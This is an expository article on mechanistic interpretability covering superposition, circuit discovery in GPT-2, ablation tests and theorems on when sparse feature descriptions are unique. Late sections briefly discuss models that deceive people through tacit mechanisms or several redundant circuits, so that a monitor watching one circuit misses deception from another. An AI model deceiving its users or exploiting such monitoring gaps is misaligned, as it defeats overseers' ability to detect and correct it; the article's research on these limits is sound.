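# Superposition and the uniqueness of circuits and functional units in neural networks

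## Features, superposition and circuits

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and training sets its constants, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect the weights, but nobody designed the method they carry out, and it is hard to work out from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to discover this method. Researchers look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, the parts of the network that together produce some behaviour. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. If so, neurons are poor candidates for the network's working parts, and it is no longer obvious that any other list of parts is the single right one.

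### Neurons, layers and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and each number is the activation of a neuron. A list of *m* numbers is also a point, or vector, in a space of *m* dimensions, so two neurons give a plane and a layer of a large language model gives a space of thousands of dimensions. The network applies a simple nonlinear function between matrix multiplications. The most common one in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

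Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. Two kinds of component do the updating: attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as

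h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the vector that encodes the token itself. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put in.

Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If the text is French, the activation vector moves along the "French" direction, and the distance it moves measures the feature's strength. With strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector is roughly f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . Some features do not fit this description, such as representations of days and months that lie on a circle. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) accept the hypothesis for some concepts but report that, as a claim about all concepts, it is false for some models.

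The field also has no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) preferred to define one as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. They wanted a definition under which "cat" and "car" are features and "cat plus car" is only a mixture. That intuition depends on the assumption that one way of dividing up the activations is better than the others.

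In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect feature directions to line up with individual neurons, since rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the network the same. Inside an MLP, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and somewhat favors features that align with them, but features often do not align. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

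### Superposition and polysemanticity

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation of such neurons, and the two are easy to confuse. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition that keeps them apart. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that the two are not at right angles.
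- A single decoder can recover the strength of every feature from the activation vector, to within a stated tolerance.

The usual score for recovery is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0.

Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, with the first feature along the first neuron's axis and the second along the second's, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron's activation becomes 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's becomes 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Both neurons are now polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the directions are still at right angles and rotating back recovers both features exactly. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident in networks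 with enough neurons to give each feature its own, because random initial weights may tie two features to one neuron and training may leave them there.

Overlap between feature directions causes interference. To read feature *i*, a linear decoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with a readout direction vᵢ. The result is the wanted signal, (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ, plus an interference term, (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, for every other active feature *j* whose direction overlaps with vᵢ. When features outnumber dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, because a space of *m* dimensions can contain at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions.

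Interference between features is tolerable for two reasons. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Most features are also rare. Very few passages of text mention any particular bridge or composer, for example, so features seldom interfere with each other.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Their directions, +1 and −1, overlap as much as two directions can.

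A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature fires, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second fires, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, also correct. If neither fires, both readings are 0. The decoder fails only when both fire, since they cancel and look exactly like nothing. That happens with probability p², and a feature's variance is p(1 − p), so for each feature

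R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.05, both features fire on one input in 400, and R² is 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.947. R² approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A purely linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 instead of 1 when the first feature fires alone, and −0.45 instead of 0 when the second fires alone. Its R² is exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h always comes from the other feature. Whether the two features count as recoverable therefore depends on which decoders one allows, and a researcher who used only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the code barely holds either feature.

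Sharing the dimension also gives a lower total squared error than using it only for f₁ and always decoding f₂ as 0. The error is 2p², or 0.005, for the shared code with the ReLU decoder and p, or 0.05, for the alternative.

Would training actually find such a code? Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, showed that it can. They trained small networks to compress *n* made-up features into *m* dimensions and then rebuild them, using x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on the more important features cost more. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were:

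| How often each feature is zero | What the trained network does |
|---|---|
| Never | Gives the two most important features directions at right angles and drops the other three |
| 80% of the time | Stores the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth |
| 90% of the time | Stores all five, arranged as a pentagon |

Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. With two features and one dimension, the trained solution switched abruptly between dropping a feature, giving it the whole dimension, and having both features share the dimension. The shared solution was W = [1, −1], the code worked through above. These results show that superposition occurs in networks whose features the experimenters defined themselves, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

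The evidence for superposition in trained language models is suggestive but indirect, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Most of it comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million elements on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Many elements had a recognisable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying some of them changed the model's output to match. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls such studies direct empirical evidence for superposition, because millions of directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of far fewer dimensions.

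The geometry is right, but the argument assumes its conclusion. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training it, so the number of elements is not a count of the model's features. In the largest of the Claude dictionaries, 65% of the elements never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, and they call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

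Evidence besides the dictionaries also supports superposition, but it has gaps. In the early layers of one family of language models, single neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three such neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. This pattern would be expected under superposition, but the study did not try to show that features outnumbered neurons. A toy model of superposition predicts that a language model's error should fall in proportion to 1/*m* as its width *m* grows, and a fit to open models gave an exponent of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only at the model's output end.

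*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also presents evidence that related features point in similar directions because they are related. If so, some of the overlap is informative and not just a side effect of fitting many features into limited space. Superposition probably does occur in language models, but its extent is unknown, and so is how much it contributes to polysemantic neurons.

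### Circuits and how researchers test them

While features describe what a network represents, a circuit is meant to describe how the network carries out a task. A graph can represent the network's computation, with a node for each component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. The nodes can also be features, which gives a finer-grained graph.

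The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They measured the model's performance by its logit difference, which is the raw score it gives the right name minus the raw score it gives the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

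"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy the name they still attend to into the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, and backups that take over when the name movers are disabled.

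How could anyone check this? The natural test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the task still gets done. Switching a component off is ablation, and something has to stand in for the missing output:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Later components may depend on the usual average output as a kind of constant, though, so zeros can break things that have nothing to do with the task.
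- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name repeats.
- Interchange ablation (also known as resample ablation or activation patching) puts in the component's output on one other input, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

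Mean and interchange ablation delete only what varies between the inputs, so they test a narrower claim than zero ablation does. Researchers can also ablate a whole node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or just a single edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they rescored known circuits, seemingly minor changes of method changed the scores a great deal, so a circuit's score depends partly on how it is tested.

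Wang and colleagues set three criteria, which many later papers have kept. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is that of the circuit when everything outside it is ablated.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so the gap between F(M) and F(C) should be small. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, which means it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone does not favour the fuller circuit.

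A circuit is **complete** if it includes every component the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A circuit made of just one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The test for completeness is to remove the same components from both the circuit and the model: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) should stay close to F(M without K). In the example, if K is the whole first mechanism, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has the second, so the gap is large. There are far too many subsets to test them all. For the IOI circuit, random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found some as high as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by this test.

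**Minimality** requires that every part of the circuit be needed. For each node *v*, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing *v* after K clearly changes F. K is included because a head with a backup may look useless until the backup is also removed. Every head in the IOI circuit met this criterion, though for some the change in F was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

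## What it would take for functional units to be unique

The tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality separate good circuits from bad ones, but they don't guarantee that only one circuit will pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that papers on circuits never state uniqueness as an assumption but imply it with phrases such as "discover the circuit". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each function of a language model comes from one mechanism, or nearly one, that stands out from any alternative. They argue that the hypothesis is false. Whether they are right depends partly on what has to be unique and by what standard.

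### Identifiability and canonical units

Méloux and colleagues call uniqueness "identifiability", a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one set of parameter values. Suppose a shop records only its total takings each day, and a statistician models the daily average as *a* + *b*, where *a* is what regular customers spend and *b* is what passers-by spend. If the total averages 100, then 60 and 40 fit the records as well as 70 and 30 do. Another year of records would give a more precise estimate of the total but wouldn't separate *a* from *b*. To separate them, the statistician needs a different kind of record or an extra assumption.

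*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, carries the idea over to neural networks. An interpretability task has three ingredients: the questions that an explanation should answer about the network, the class of explanations that researchers will admit, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. If a(q) is the true answer to question q and sₑ(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, then the explanation's expected error is

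L(e) = E[D(a(q), sₑ(q))],

averaged over the questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest L, apart from changes that everyone agrees to ignore, such as renumbering the parts. In circuit discovery, the admissible explanations are subgraphs. The question is what the network outputs when a researcher ablates everything outside the subgraph, and D is a distance between the two outputs.

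Under this definition, we can say whether GPT-2 has a unique circuit for indirect object identification only after choosing the type of ablation, the set of sentences and the error measure. As long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and allowing more kinds of explanation can only enlarge it.

A unique list of parts could still leave out half of what the network represents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, therefore ask for more. They call a set of units canonical if it meets three conditions:

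- It is unique, so no different list would do equally well.
- It is complete, so no feature is missing.
- It is atomic, so no unit on it breaks down into smaller ones.

Researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads would meet these conditions, and later that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find units that did. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes and concluded that enlarging them is unlikely to be enough to find such units. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

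### Four questions about a network's parts

People who call a network's functional parts ill-defined may be worried about any of four different things.

It may be unclear which directions in a layer's activation space are the features. In a layer with two neurons, the activation vector (1, 1) lies one unit along each neuron's axis. It also lies 1.41 units along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and zero units along the other diagonal. Either pair of directions can describe every point in the plane exactly, so accurate reconstruction cannot show which pair the network uses. This ambiguity does not depend on superposition. Shi and colleagues stress that recovering unknown features requires added assumptions, usually that only a few features are active at once.

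It may be unclear how finely to divide the features. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. One list has six features, three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. Another list has nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates one. Both lists describe every input without error. A training method that rewards sparse activity will favour the nine, although the six look more basic. Leask and colleagues also cite a dictionary element for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three elements in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

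Requiring functional units to be atomic does not obviously make them unique. For example, "dog" divides into breeds, which makes "greyhound" look like the smaller unit. But one can also describe a greyhound as a dog with additional properties, which makes "dog" the smaller unit.

A third doubt concerns which components form the circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models riddles with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from the model's run on an easier question, whose answer was the intermediate step, and copied them into its run on the riddle. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate step above the right answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons and found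 that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the ranking on their own. This doesn't show that either subset was enough to produce the right answer, only that each was enough to spoil it. Still, a researcher who had found only one of them might easily have reported it as the group responsible.

Even when the components are settled, it may be unclear which algorithm they run. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tried to match each neuron with a logic gate. One neuron was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one of them was 1, and least active when both were. Reading the neuron as a gate requires choosing a cut-off above which it counts as on. A cut-off near 0 makes it a NAND gate, which is on unless both inputs are 1, while a cut-off of 0.32 makes it a NOR gate,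 which is on only if both inputs are 0. Each reading fits into a consistent account of how the whole circuit computes XOR. They listed 24 consistent accounts for this circuit, which has five neurons after the inputs.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Researchers could agree on every feature in a model and still find two separate mechanisms for the same task. They could also agree on every component of a circuit but disagree about what it computes.

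### From superposition to non-unique circuits

The word "overcomplete" has two meanings in this debate. A set of directions is overcomplete if it has more members than the space has dimensions, like three directions in a plane. A set of circuits is overcomplete if the circuits outnumber the parts they are made of, or share some of those parts.

Overcomplete directions are neither sufficient nor necessary for ambiguity about which neurons a task uses. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, two features share one dimension, but there is only one neuron, so any circuit for either feature must include it. Now suppose two neurons carry the same feature and either is enough for the task. One feature in two dimensions is not overcomplete, but the first neuron, the second neuron, and the two together are each a circuit for the task.

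Chen and colleagues' main finding is about circuits. They found many for a single task, with few connections in common. Their proposed cause, superposition, is about directions, so it takes an argument to get from one to the other. A simple version goes like this:

1. A network represents more features than it has neurons.
2. So neurons are not its functional units.
3. So the units must come from an overcomplete description, with more directions than dimensions.
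4. Overcomplete descriptions are not unique.
5. So circuits built from these units are not unique.

Whether features outnumber neurons is an empirical question. Toy models learn to represent more features than they have neurons, but the evidence from language models is indirect. The count also depends on how finely one divides the features, since the network with coloured shapes has either six or nine.

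Step 2 is partly arithmetic, since features that outnumber neurons cannot each have their own neuron. But concluding that neurons are not the units also requires assuming that a unit should stand for a single feature. Even under that assumption, some neurons might qualify. According to Yavuz, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many individual MLP neurons in language models are already interpretable.

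Step 3 is true by definition if the units are features and every feature is a direction. Existing evidence supports the claim that features are directions for only some features. Looking for the units among activations is also a choice, and some researchers look for them in the weights instead.

Whether an overcomplete description is unique depends on what one requires of it. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 1) can be described as one unit of each of the first two, as 1.41 units of the third, or as any of infinitely many mixtures, so exact reconstruction alone never determines how active each feature is. If one also requires the fewest active features, only the description with 1.41 units of the third remains. Mathematicians can prove when a requirement like this leaves one answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether real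 networks meet the conditions.

The last step is the least secure, because two lists of features might give circuits that look different yet translate into each other. The circuit for indirect object identification consists of attention heads, not features, so doubts about the right list of features do not automatically apply to it. The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, because a network with a backup mechanism has two circuits for one task whether or not it has superposition.

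### The strong feature hypothesis

One can accept that the units form an overcomplete set and still expect there to be a single right set. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) attributes a view of this kind, the strong feature hypothesis, to much of the field. Under this hypothesis, all, or nearly all, of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, and each of these directions has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

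Smith accepts that many features are directions and that networks can store more of them than they have dimensions. But finding many examples does not show that everything in the network is like the examples. Smith's other objections are to the catalogue:

- Concepts such as "dog" can be split or combined almost at will, and a dictionary that keeps growing could end up with one element for every example in its training data. Smith credits this last point to Leo Gao, who studied sparse autoencoders at OpenAI.
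- Some useful variables may have no meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could interpret that counter without knowing the program around it.
- A feature's meaning may depend on what the network does with it. In small language models, Smith found dictionary elements that marked nouns as singular or plural in one grammatical task. In the texts that activated them most strongly, the same elements seemed to have narrower roles.
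- A network may know something without having any feature for it. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit. A chess player has to respect the way knights move, but a collection of habits could produce legal knight moves with no part that stands for the rule.

Not all of these cases threaten uniqueness. The counter could be one entry in a unique list of directions, though researchers would struggle to label it. The "dog" example is a more serious problem for canonical units because it leaves unclear which entries are atomic. Tacit knowledge would leave the list incomplete no matter how many entries it had.

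In the discussion below the essay, Smith argued that if the stronger versions of the hypothesis are true, a wide enough or well-tuned autoencoder should converge on a fixed set of true features. This prediction is testable, but Smith knew of no evidence that it holds, even in toy models. Smith later thought that "is wrong" would have been better than "could be wrong" in the essay's title. Smith also thought that the field had largely moved away from the view, though sparse autoencoders remained useful for exploration.

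The hypothesis matters for safety because it supports a simple plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. Smith traces this plan to Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models. If the list were complete and the labels reliable, finding no deception feature would be strong evidence that the model had no mechanism for deception. But if deception can be tacit, the search could find no such feature in a model that regularly deceives people.

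### Whether an explanation has to be unique

In the poster for their paper, Méloux and colleagues list three ways researchers can respond when several explanations pass the same tests: change the criteria, change what they expect of an explanation, or conclude that uniqueness may be unattainable.

Stricter criteria appeal to anyone who thinks a network really runs one particular algorithm, since finding it requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Preferring simpler explanations helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues question why a completely different candidate should be rejected for having one more node, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where two minimal explanations are mirror images, so no symmetric preference can decide between them. Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly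 summarises a complicated system. An explanation that met its full standard would account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for anything it left out.

A stricter test should sometimes leave more than one circuit, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of ambiguity. In underspecification, the observations are too weak to distinguish between explanations. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. If a model has two working mechanisms for deception, a good test should find both. So on the strict view, a researcher who claims to have found "the" circuit for deception has to show that a serious search found no rivals, because a high faithfulness score does not rule them out.

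The second response is to require less of explanations. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal. Uniqueness is not part of this definition. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute over a method for finding where a network stores a variable. Critics had shown that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation might misdescribe the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let researchers predict and change the model's behaviour.

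For deception, giving up on uniqueness for practical reasons works better for some purposes than for others. One working circuit is enough to make a model deceive in an experiment. To stop it from deceiving, researchers need to disable every circuit that could produce deception, and a monitor that watches only one circuit will miss deception produced by another. Barez and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether a computation is sufficient for a behaviour or is only one of several that jointly produce it. Prediction has a similar problem, since two explanations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on new ones. Researchers who give up on uniqueness may therefore still need completeness, which is also hard to show. They would claim to have found *a* circuit for deception, and then report what it has allowed people to predict or prevent.

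The third response draws on contrastive underdetermination, the idea from the philosophy of science that the evidence may not determine which of several rival theories is correct. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They suggest that explanations of neural networks may be underdetermined too. This differs from the harmless practice of explaining things at different levels or for different purposes, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and type of explanation fixed.

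The comparison with mechanics fits some of the four questions better than others. It fits the two readings of the XOR neuron fairly well, since they describe the same activations and differ only in where they put the cut-off. It fits less well when two circuits contain different neurons. Researchers can intervene on any part of a network, so they can disable a neuron that belongs to only one of the circuits and test whether the model depends on it. If either circuit can do the task alone, both are real parts of the model, and the model has two ways to do the task.

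When several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. How much the variety matters depends on whether the explanations are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats structurally different circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters as one class because they perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies the use of circuit explanations as evidence for regulators, concludes that the circuits it examines are not interchangeable. If a developer told a regulator that the circuit for deception was inactive, and other circuits had passed the same tests, the regulator would need to know whether those circuits were interchangeable with the reported one.

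## When an overcomplete code has only one sparse reading

An activation vector can have only one sparse description even when feature directions outnumber dimensions, provided that few enough features are active at once. How few depends on the directions, and identifying the description is much harder when researchers also have to discover the directions. Still, the possibility of a unique description means that the argument from superposition to non-unique circuits relies on a false premise, that overcomplete descriptions are never unique.

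### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, whose directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sometimes learn this arrangement. The dot product of any two directions is −1/2. The three directions add up to zero, so raising the strengths of all three features by the same amount leaves the activation vector unchanged. For example, 2w₁ + w₂ is the same vector as 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃, and there are infinitely many other ways to write it.

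If at most two features can be active, only three of these descriptions remain: 2w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₃, and −w₂ − 2w₃. If strengths also cannot be negative, only 2w₁ + w₂ remains. Under these two rules, every point in the plane has exactly one description.

Requiring few features with positive strengths does not give a unique description for every set of directions. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the point (2, 1) is two units of the first and one of the second, but it is also one unit of the first and 1.41 of the third. Both descriptions use two features with positive strengths, so they meet the requirements equally well.

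A unique description can also be wrong. If all three features in the 120-degree code fire equally, they cancel out and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when none of them fires. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish these two cases. The sparsity rule picks "none active" for both, so it is reliable only if the network always keeps at least one of the three features off.

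Even when the rules give the right answer, a simple decoder may miss it. Suppose a decoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each feature direction and applies a ReLU. Given w₁ alone, it correctly returns strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Given 2w₁ + w₂, it returns 1.5, 0 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, so it misses the second feature.

### When the directions are known

The number of features that can be active before a second equally sparse description becomes possible depends on the spark of the set of directions. The spark is the size of the smallest group in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. The 120-degree code has a spark of 3, because no two of its directions lie on the same line but w₃ = −w₁ − w₂.

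In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that if a description has fewer than half as many active features as the spark, every other description of the same vector uses more features. Suppose that two different descriptions of the same vector each use at most *k* features. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero, so the spark is at most 2*k*. If the spark is larger than 2*k*, there cannot be two such descriptions. In the 120-degree code, this guarantees uniqueness for one active feature, and the ban on negative strengths extends the guarantee to two.

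The total number of features does not appear in this condition. In a space of *m* dimensions, the spark can be as high as *m* + 1, and *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) notes that almost every choice of directions ensures uniqueness with up to *m*/2 active features. A layer with 768 dimensions could therefore hold 24,576 features, and a vector made from 384 of them would still have only one description using 384 or fewer.

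In practice, nobody can compute the spark of a set that large, since even checking whether it exceeds 2*k* is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. It is much easier to compute the coherence μ, which is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two directions of length 1. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, so a description with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features is unique. But when *d* directions crowd into *m* dimensions, the Welch bound sets a minimum:

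μ ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.036, so the coherence test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active features. The gap between 14 and 384 exists because the test is crude, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating the limits of a coherence proof as limits on recovery.

Even when a description is unique, finding it by trying every combination of features is NP-hard, as *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* explains in applying these methods to genetics. Researchers usually avoid this by minimising the sum of the features' absolute strengths instead of the number of active features, a problem that linear programming can solve.

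The theory behind this shortcut is compressed sensing, and Templeton and colleagues describe superposition as arguably just an application of such ideas to neural networks. Its central result is that the shortcut can recover every combination of *k* active features exactly if the number of dimensions is

m = O(k log(d/k)),

where O hides a constant factor. The directions have to be suitable, which roughly means that adding up a few of them gives a vector of about the length one would expect if they were at right angles. Random directions usually qualify. For 32 active features out of 24,576, k log(d/k) is about 213 (before the constant).

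However, a neuron in the next layer only takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple function to the result, so it cannot run a linear program. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, whichever *k* features are active. For a fixed ε, they proved that about (k²/log k) log(d/k) dimensions are necessary and about k² log d are enough. With *k* = 32 active features out of *d* = 24,576, these expressions are roughly 2,000 and 10,000, again ignoring constant factors.

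The k² arises because interference from active features adds up. If every readout overlaps with every other feature by less than ε/k, then *k* active features cause a total error of at most ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√m, so making them *k* times smaller takes about k² times as many dimensions. To show that no other arrangement does much better, Garg and colleagues proved that in too narrow a layer, some readout must overlap noticeably with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, so on some input their errors all add up. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout doesn't help much either, at least for features that are either on or off.

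This is a worst case. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that about *k* log *d* dimensions are enough for a linear reader to succeed with high probability on any given set of active features. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, so the error grows like √*k* instead of *k*.

A layer's activations may have exactly one sparse description, which an optimisation program can find, but that description may include features that the next layer cannot read in a single step. It would be odd to call such a feature a functional unit of the network just because it appears in the only sparse description.

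### When the directions have to be learned

In compressed sensing, the directions are known in advance. Interpretability researchers have only the activation vectors and must work out both the directions and their strengths, a problem called dictionary learning. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the solution can still be unique, up to the order and scale of the directions and strengths.

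"Up to order" means that it doesn't matter which feature comes first on the list. "Up to scale" means that doubling the length of a direction and halving the feature's strength on every input makes no difference. Reversing a direction and the sign of its strengths is equally harmless. In symbols, let W hold the true directions and f the true strengths, and suppose that another dictionary B with strengths b gives the same activation vectors. The answer is unique if it always follows that

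W = BPD and b = PDf,

where P only reorders the features and D only rescales them.

The proof is easy when one feature is active at a time. The activation vectors then lie on lines through the origin, one for each feature. A dictionary that describes each vector with one element needs an element on every line, so if it has only as many elements as there are features, it has exactly one on each line. With two features active at a time, the vectors fill planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1, so the intersection identifies that direction. Hillar and Sommer extended this idea to any number *k* of active features.

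Their theorem has demanding assumptions:

- No more than *k* features are ever active, and the spark of the true directions exceeds 2*k*.
- The activation vectors contain nothing except these features, so there is no noise.
- The competing dictionary has the right number of elements and also uses at most *k* of them at a time.
- The data include every combination of *k* features several times, with varied strengths.

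If the strengths are drawn at random, *k* + 1 examples of each combination are enough. With 1,000 features, ten of them active in each example, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ examples. Hillar and Sommer report that experiments tend to succeed with less data than the theorem requires.

The coloured shapes from the previous section show why strengths have to vary. If "blue" and "square" always have a strength of 1 when active, every blue square produces the same activation vector. The list of nine combinations is then sparser, because it describes each input with one element, while the list of three colours and three shapes needs two. If the two strengths vary independently, the vectors for blue squares spread over part of a plane, so one fixed combination can no longer describe them all, but a colour and a shape still can. The data can therefore sometimes determine how finely to divide features, but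 only if the features vary in strength.

Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed several of these assumptions. They showed that when noise is small enough, the error in the learned directions grows only in proportion to it, and that not every combination has to occur. They also allowed the dictionary to be too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

That last allowance can be small. Suppose the features form a ring and the combinations in the data are all the runs of ten neighbouring features. The theorem then guarantees that a dictionary 5% too large contains at least 55% of the true directions, but it guarantees nothing if the dictionary is more than about 11% too large. Some limit on size is unavoidable because, as Leo Gao pointed out, the dictionary could otherwise have one element for every example.

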